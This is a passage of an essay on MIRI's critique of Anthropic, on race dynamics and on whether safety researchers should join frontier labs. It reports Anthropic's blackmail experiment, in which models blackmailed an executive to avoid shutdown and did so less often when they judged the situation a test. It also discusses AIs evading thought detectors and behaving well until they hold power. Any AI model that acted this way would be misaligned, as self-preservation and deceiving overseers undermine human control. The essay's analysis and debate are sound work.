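Amodei's long essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is a good test of Bensinger's claims because Amodei chose its subject and wording himself. It describes AI that is more skilled than the most capable humans, works on its own for weeks, and can order materials or direct experiments. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote it to jar people and start a public debate because he thought governments, companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong. That aim is hard to reconcile with a campaign to reassure people.

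In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz calls Amodei's essay good in many respects and a mildly positive sign about Anthropic, but still finds it too soft. He objects that Amodei wrote of "autonomy risks" instead of saying that AI might take over or that everyone might die. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought readers who skimmed the essay might miss how much Amodei believed was at stake. He also thought it implied that Anthropic had the technical problem covered, provided the company held a small lead, and he did not think many of its safety staff would agree.

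The essay also criticizes the pessimists, though Amodei does not name MIRI. He blames part of the backlash against AI safety on people who sounded quasi-religious or like science fiction. He then says the pessimists' argument rests on a hidden assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers find instead that models are psychologically complex and inherit many humanlike motives from their training data.

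Bensinger and Mowshowitz called this a straw man. Yudkowsky has long said that the number of goals makes no difference. If a superintelligence wants paperclips, staples and a hundred other things, it still has reason to take all the matter and energy it can get, and human survival needn't be among its goals. He talks about a single goal because that makes the mechanics easier to explain. One of Mowshowitz's readers defended Amodei by arguing that such a superintelligence would behave as though it had one narrow goal, however many it had. The same reader thought Amodei's real mistake was to call this a hidden assumption when the pessimists had argued for it at length. That seems the fairest reading. Amodei described the conclusion roughly correctly but left out the reasoning, so his evidence about today's models doesn't address that reasoning.

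The text supports Bensinger on China. Amodei wrote that even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable". He argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. Bensinger noticed that the same essay calls the pessimists' doubts about alignment self-fulfilling. He thought that description fitted Amodei's doubts about China much better, since governments are less likely to attempt an agreement that a leading AI executive has told them is impossible. Zarkesh similarly complains that Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" views have set back cooperation.

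There is a little evidence of how this looks from China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, who especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies' models would improve whether he worked or not. Anthropic gives almost exactly the same reason for racing. One researcher's post isn't evidence of what agreement the Chinese government would sign, but it suggests that distrust of Anthropic gives people in China a motive to keep racing.

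Alexander countered that most of the AI safety field was sensibly pursuing a portfolio of strategies, while MIRI and a few campaigners for a pause tried to sabotage everyone else's strategies to force people into their own. Bensinger asked how that would work, and whether an interpretability researcher at Anthropic would give up because MIRI's staff criticised the company on Twitter. He also recalled that when MIRI privately doubted OpenAI in its early days, people told it that supporting Sam Altman and Elon Musk was crucial because Demis Hassabis could not be trusted. Alexander's worry has some basis, since criticism of the most careful lab could leave the field to less careful ones. But if that were a reason for silence, nobody could ever criticise the most careful lab for taking too little care.

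### The duty to change the circumstances

In his November 2026 article, Soares argues that anyone building superintelligence must also do everything possible to change the circumstances. He argues from Anthropic's own view of the world, taking its leaders at their word that the danger is large and that they cannot stop the race by themselves. He does not ask them to accept that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone.

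At a minimum, this duty would require a company to speak plainly. Soares describes a television interview in September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares writes that Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. The duty would presumably also require the company to use its influence to support the sort of international agreement that MIRI has sought since 2024, so that no lab has to choose between racing and letting a less careful one win. A company could do this and keep training models in the meantime, so the article leaves more room for compromise than the title of his book does.

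Anthropic can point to its support for SB 53. In the October reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei told Calvin that the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Amodei had also called publicly for companies to pace the frontier. These are real attempts to change the circumstances. The call for pacing is hard to reconcile with his claim in January that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, and he seems to have moved toward MIRI's position.

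The rest of Anthropic's record is mixed. Samin accused the company of working to weaken an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, and New York's RAISE Act. The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have overridden parts of state law and required the government to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino replied for the company that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, though the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He promised to revise the wording on state law. Mowshowitz thought the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. Opening with that draft shows that Anthropic was not doing everything in its power to change the circumstances.

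### Was anyone reassured?

The legitimation claim is true only if some people would have opposed the race, or stayed out of it, had Anthropic not made it look responsible. There is little evidence of this among the general public. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was shocked by what Hubinger and others said in September 2026, although Amodei had signed a public statement about extinction more than three years earlier, so the message clearly had not reached everyone. This fits Bensinger's complaint about the volume of the warnings, but also a public that heard them and was unconcerned.

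Other observers took these warnings for advertising. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who regard Anthropic's statements as scaremongering for marketing. It notes that the company called Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, then released a version with guardrails two months later. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He adds that in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad.

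Alexander is probably right about the motives, but the cynics point to a different way a safety-focused lab could do harm. People may reasonably doubt that anyone who feared a technology that much would sell it. If they do, Anthropic's business weakens the warning even when its leaders state it plainly, and better phrasing would not help much. The warnings might still do more good than harm. Zarkesh, who thinks the company has made the race worse, credits it with doing an enormous amount to raise awareness of the risks.

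The evidence is much better for people close to the company. Zarkesh says its founding premise was a large part of why he joined. Samin reports that Nishad Singh, an executive at FTX, which also invested early, shared Dustin Moskovitz's impression that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier. The critic who answered Karnofsky had heard from employees for years that the RSP was a real commitment. These people already thought AI was dangerous, and Anthropic persuaded them that building it there was a sensible response.

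## Should safety researchers work inside such a lab?

Someone can believe that Anthropic does more harm than good and still think that a particular alignment researcher should take a job there. The company will train its next model whether or not that researcher joins, and will probably hire somebody else if they decline. The decision therefore depends on how much better the researcher would be than the next candidate, and on what they could do elsewhere.

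Almost anyone at a harmful company could reason this way, so the argument deserves suspicion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In his post about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he accepts that new employees should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the institution already does. A good recruiter or engineer at a harmful company, for example, helps it do more harm. Carlsmith thinks the presumption fails when a person's own work pushes the other way strongly enough. That might be true of a researcher who publishes a safety method that every lab can use, or one who shows that their employer's model is dangerous.

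Safety work doesn't automatically pass this test. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, told Wiblin in July 2025 that safety work which does nothing for capabilities is probably bad safety work. Safety work aims to make models do what people want, and customers pay for that too. He is probably right about most such work, which means that safety researchers also help the company sell its product. Nanda replies that safety teams start on problems earlier. Under commercial pressure alone, a company would fix each problem in a hurry, usually by adding more training examples, and he doesn't expect that to work for deception.

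### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect the research to fail

Yudkowsky gave most of the argument for the futility claim in June 2022 in "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect disaster. Developers train a model by scoring what it does and adjusting it. He argues that they can't do this for the behaviour that matters most, because if an AI seized power and killed everyone, no one would be left to correct it. They have to train the model while it is too weak to be dangerous and hope that it still behaves well once it is strong enough to seize power.

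Yudkowsky expects that hope to fail. Evolution selected humans only for passing on their genes, and it produced people who use contraception. He thinks training will likewise leave an AI with drives that match the training target only under the conditions it was trained in. Reading the model's thoughts would be of limited help, because if developers train a model against a detector of bad thoughts, they partly teach it to have bad thoughts the detector misses.

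Soares added in July 2022 that an AI's abilities will probably carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. False beliefs and bad plans lead to failure in any situation, and failure corrects them, but nothing similar corrects an AI whose goals differ from ours. He reviewed several other researchers' plans and thought most did not address this problem.

Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not let its makers try again. They compare alignment to building a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs after launch. They don't say that alignment is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably manage it, but that nobody will get the many attempts needed to write that textbook.

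Most people on Anthropic's safety teams would agree that a failure with a real superintelligence could be final. They disagree with Yudkowsky about how much anyone can learn beforehand from weaker models. His position allows that researchers can learn something from them. But in his 2021 scenario, where a careful lab holds back and a later one doesn't, even successful research saves nobody unless someone can stop the other developers.

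### The blackmail experiment

An experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025 shows what researchers can learn from today's models. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at an invented company and told it to promote American competitiveness. The model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, though nobody had told it to use the affair.

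The researchers tested 16 models from several developers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals. Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in real use and wanted to find the problem before it caused harm.

News reports such as Fortune's (2026) describe Claude as trying to prevent its own shutdown. Critics suspected that it was playing along with an obvious story, since the scenario's instructions told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. One critic rewrote the scenario without that wording and ran it ten times. Claude helped with the change or did nothing, apart from sometimes emailing a colleague to warn of a possible scam. But Claude apparently still used blackmail when the critic deleted the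 same words from the original scenario. Defenders replied that models had also used blackmail in versions where the company's goals matched their own and only their replacement was at stake.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training at several companies did not reliably prevent blackmail, even in a crude test. It is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in a real office, and weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would do. In one variant, Claude first judged whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it judged the situation real, and in under 7% of those where it judged the situation a test. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon calling models that detect when people are testing them "just a daily fact" of the work.

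Holden Karnofsky, who defends working inside such labs, sees the same difficulty. He told Wiblin that a misaligned AI's best strategy might be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of almost everything. That would leave researchers in "an almost impossible position", because they would have no bad behaviour to study. Soares has made nearly the same point. Experiments like this one can catch an AI that misbehaves early, but they may miss one that waits until it is in charge.

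This experiment is also weaker evidence than it might seem for taking a job at a frontier lab, because outsiders can do much of the work of showing that a problem exists. The researchers could test competitors' models without working for those competitors, and the critic ran new versions of the experiment from outside Anthropic. An insider does have better access to a model's training and can press colleagues to change it.

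### Why some people went in

Evan Hubinger left MIRI for Anthropic in early 2023. He said he had nothing against MIRI and his beliefs about AI safety had not changed much, but language models were becoming frightening and he wanted to be closer to them. He thought Anthropic was doing some of the best safety research anywhere, and he took its refusal to publish much of its capabilities work as a sign of good intentions, because the lab was giving something up. He also said its work on capabilities "absolutely has negative externalities", such as more competition between labs.

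As a relative pessimist, Hubinger favoured bets with a wide range of outcomes. If the default outcome is bad, a risky strategy that sometimes succeeds can beat a cautious one that rarely does. Someone who fully accepted the futility claim would expect such a bet to add competition with no chance of success, so Hubinger must have thought that research inside the company had a real chance. He described himself as quite uncertain about the company's strategy.

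He later led a team whose duties included looking for mistakes Anthropic might be making, and he asked outsiders for suggestions. One reader doubted that the team would ever challenge the beliefs behind the company's strategy. Another thought Anthropic acted as though its models were very unlikely to be scheming, and that strong evidence to the contrary might change the company's course. An employee who produced such evidence would clearly be pushing against the institution's direction.

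Karnofsky told Wiblin that too many AI developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He therefore rejects the usual picture of the race, in which every company would like to slow down but is afraid to do so alone. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, these developers would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, and he thought the overall effect would be bad.

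He sees three ways for a competitive lab to reduce the danger. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for others to copy, attract recruits to responsible companies so that the others have to improve, and tell the world what the strongest models can do. His model for the first is a campaign that Open Philanthropy funded while he ran the organisation, in which activists persuaded food companies to promise cage-free eggs. The change was cheap enough for companies to accept and still helped the hens. The comparison fits measures such as filters against misuse, but it fits much less well if the only adequate measure is to stop training stronger models, which would be expensive for any competitor.

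Karnofsky's hopes for alignment depend on a period when AIs are roughly as capable as people. He thinks fairly simple precautions might let people get useful work from AIs even if they are somewhat misaligned, and that a few months could yield "millions of person-years" of research before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect lessons from that period to fail once the AIs became much more capable. Karnofsky gives roughly even odds that things go well even if humanity remains reckless. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, so he has a large financial stake in it, which is a reason to check his argument against the views of people with a smaller stake.

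Nanda, a former Anthropic employee according to 80,000 Hours' transcript, makes a more practical case. He once assumed that a large company would already be doing anything profitable and would block anything that wasn't, leaving a safety team little to change. He now thinks this is badly wrong, because busy managers overlook many safety improvements that nobody opposes, and they more readily accept a fix when somebody has already written the code. At DeepMind, a few senior people persuade the rest of the company, while most of the safety staff supply them with evidence and working methods.

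This explains how one more researcher can do good at a company whose overall direction they can't change. But it applies only to changes that nobody minds much. Nanda also warned Wiblin that simply joining a lab because you care about safety isn't much of a plan. For companies with less interest in safety, he would send only people who can work with colleagues they seriously disagree with and still think independently. He himself finds it hard to keep thinking independently.

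### Carlsmith's replies to the objections

Carlsmith answered the main objections to his own move, including the charge that Anthropic does net harm. He expects it to do net good, though he is less sure than he would like. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he admits that this exercise can mislead, because one also has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Even if he thought Anthropic did net harm, that would not settle his decision. He knows people doing good safety work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

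Some people think safety advocates should concentrate on capability restraint, his term for slowing or halting frontier development by enforced agreement, and should pursue it from outside the labs because the companies will resist. He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he also wants people to do alignment research, because most plans for a pause use the time it gains for that research. He adds that labs can promote restraint themselves by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation. But he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do such things when they would badly hurt its business, as a halt would.

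Carlsmith's reply about the concentration of talent is weaker. Anthropic has hired so many safety researchers that the field may suffer from groupthink, lose people willing to criticise the company, and depend too much on one organisation. He calls this a real concern and says he is mostly "biting the bullet" by adding to it, because he thinks his job is better done at Anthropic. That may justify his own move, but the problem remains if hundreds of people justify theirs the same way.

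Before joining, he negotiated what he could say in public. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expects confidential information and social pressure to limit his public writing, and says he would treat a serious loss of it as a strong reason to leave.

Money and social ties could also distort his judgment. Carlsmith says he formed and published his main views before joining, will keep talking to people outside, and will arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave or to see Anthropic's shares fall. A commenter asked why someone who would help shape Claude's behaviour should accept shares at all. Another Anthropic employee answered that their own shares hardly affected their decisions, that they had pledged half to charity, and that colleagues and friends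 probably influenced them far more. A reader pointed out that people don't notice every influence on their decisions, and the employee accepted that risk. If anything, the point about colleagues and friends strengthens the worry, since donating shares doesn't remove their influence.

A reader of MIRI's published debates described a similar pressure on the whole field. Many alignment jobs and grants make sense only if Yudkowsky is wrong about how hard alignment is, so organisations have trouble taking his arguments seriously even when their members find them convincing.

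Finally, Carlsmith's move might suggest that he approves of Anthropic. He accepts that it sends some signal, since he trusts the company more than some of its competitors. To limit this, he listed his disagreements in the post. He is more worried about misalignment than the typical person there, would probably push harder for regulation, and thinks the company's former secret non-disparagement agreements were bad. People who read all this will not mistake his job for an endorsement, but most people will hear only that someone well known for worrying about AI joined Anthropic.

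He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's whole future in double digits, and concedes that Anthropic itself might cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that the best available plan is to get lucky or have imperfect AIs solve the problem quickly. He thinks a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence yet, and he supports enforced restraint to prevent it. He also sees a problem with his own assignment, since most of the danger may come from AIs that ignore their written instructions, in which case better instructions would not help much.

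### Coxon, Hubinger and Bengio

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He argued that rushing through alignment would require extraordinary confidence that no better path existed. He was optimistic about coordination, and thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

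His case is an imperfect test of whether safety researchers should leave. He had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, helping to build capable models. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast competitors, but he feared that pressure would make it cut corners later. He gave up Anthropic shares that would have vested two months later, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

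In his public reply agreeing with Coxon, Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another researcher there, wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones, and that developers carried on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they thought their rivals less responsible. Hubinger did not explain in his reply why he stayed. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) plausibly infers that he finds the argument about rivals good enough.

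Joe Benton's departure is a better test. He worked on Anthropic's safety team under Hubinger and left about two weeks before he published his reasons. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he shares Coxon's view of the risk and that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. He thinks governments will not restrain AI while only the companies can see what happens at the frontier. So he was joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, to show that outside checks are possible. He thought he was more useful somewhere else, though he didn't call inside research worthless. Any safety researcher with an offer from Anthropic has to make the same comparison.

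In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, appealed to researchers who had trained with him or built on his work. He said he had once believed what he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources for doing good, but argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

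Bengio does not accept the futility claim. He thinks technical work can succeed, but wants people to do it where shareholders don't set the pace. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build safe AI, and the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Fortune describes his plan for a core model that has no agenda, makes only honest predictions and could help oversee more powerful AI agents. He was also recruiting, and wrote that organisations like his lack "time, and people like you".

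### What divides people who agree about the danger

Hubinger and Karnofsky both think a catastrophe is a real possibility, and both work at Anthropic, so how much risk people see doesn't explain whether they work at such a lab. Yudkowsky and Soares differ from most of the others in thinking that technical research is futile. Hubinger and Bengio both think it might work, so that question doesn't explain why they differ on working inside a lab.

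They disagree mainly about whether the race will continue whatever individuals do or whether their choices help sustain it. Karnofsky thinks the other developers will race regardless, so leaving would give up his influence and achieve nothing. Carlsmith largely agrees about the most reckless developers, so he doesn't ask Anthropic to shut down alone, though he says it may one day have to drop out of the race. Coxon thinks labs can still coordinate. He told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps people justify pushing ahead. Bengio rejects both the claim that America must beat China and each company's claim that it must beat the others.

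Coxon's resignation is some evidence that leaving a lab can do more than remove one worker. His post had more than 115 million views within days. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a surge of attention to AI risk, which the heads of frontier companies increased by calling for a slowdown. It's hard to say how much of this Coxon caused, because more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

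He also had help from people who stayed. An outsider could have dismissed a researcher who quit after four months, but that became much harder once Hubinger, Anthropic's own alignment lead, had said he was right. Hubinger could give that support only because he still worked there. The tenth resignation will probably attract less attention than the first, and if most of the worried researchers leave, fewer people inside will be able to confirm what the next person to quit says.
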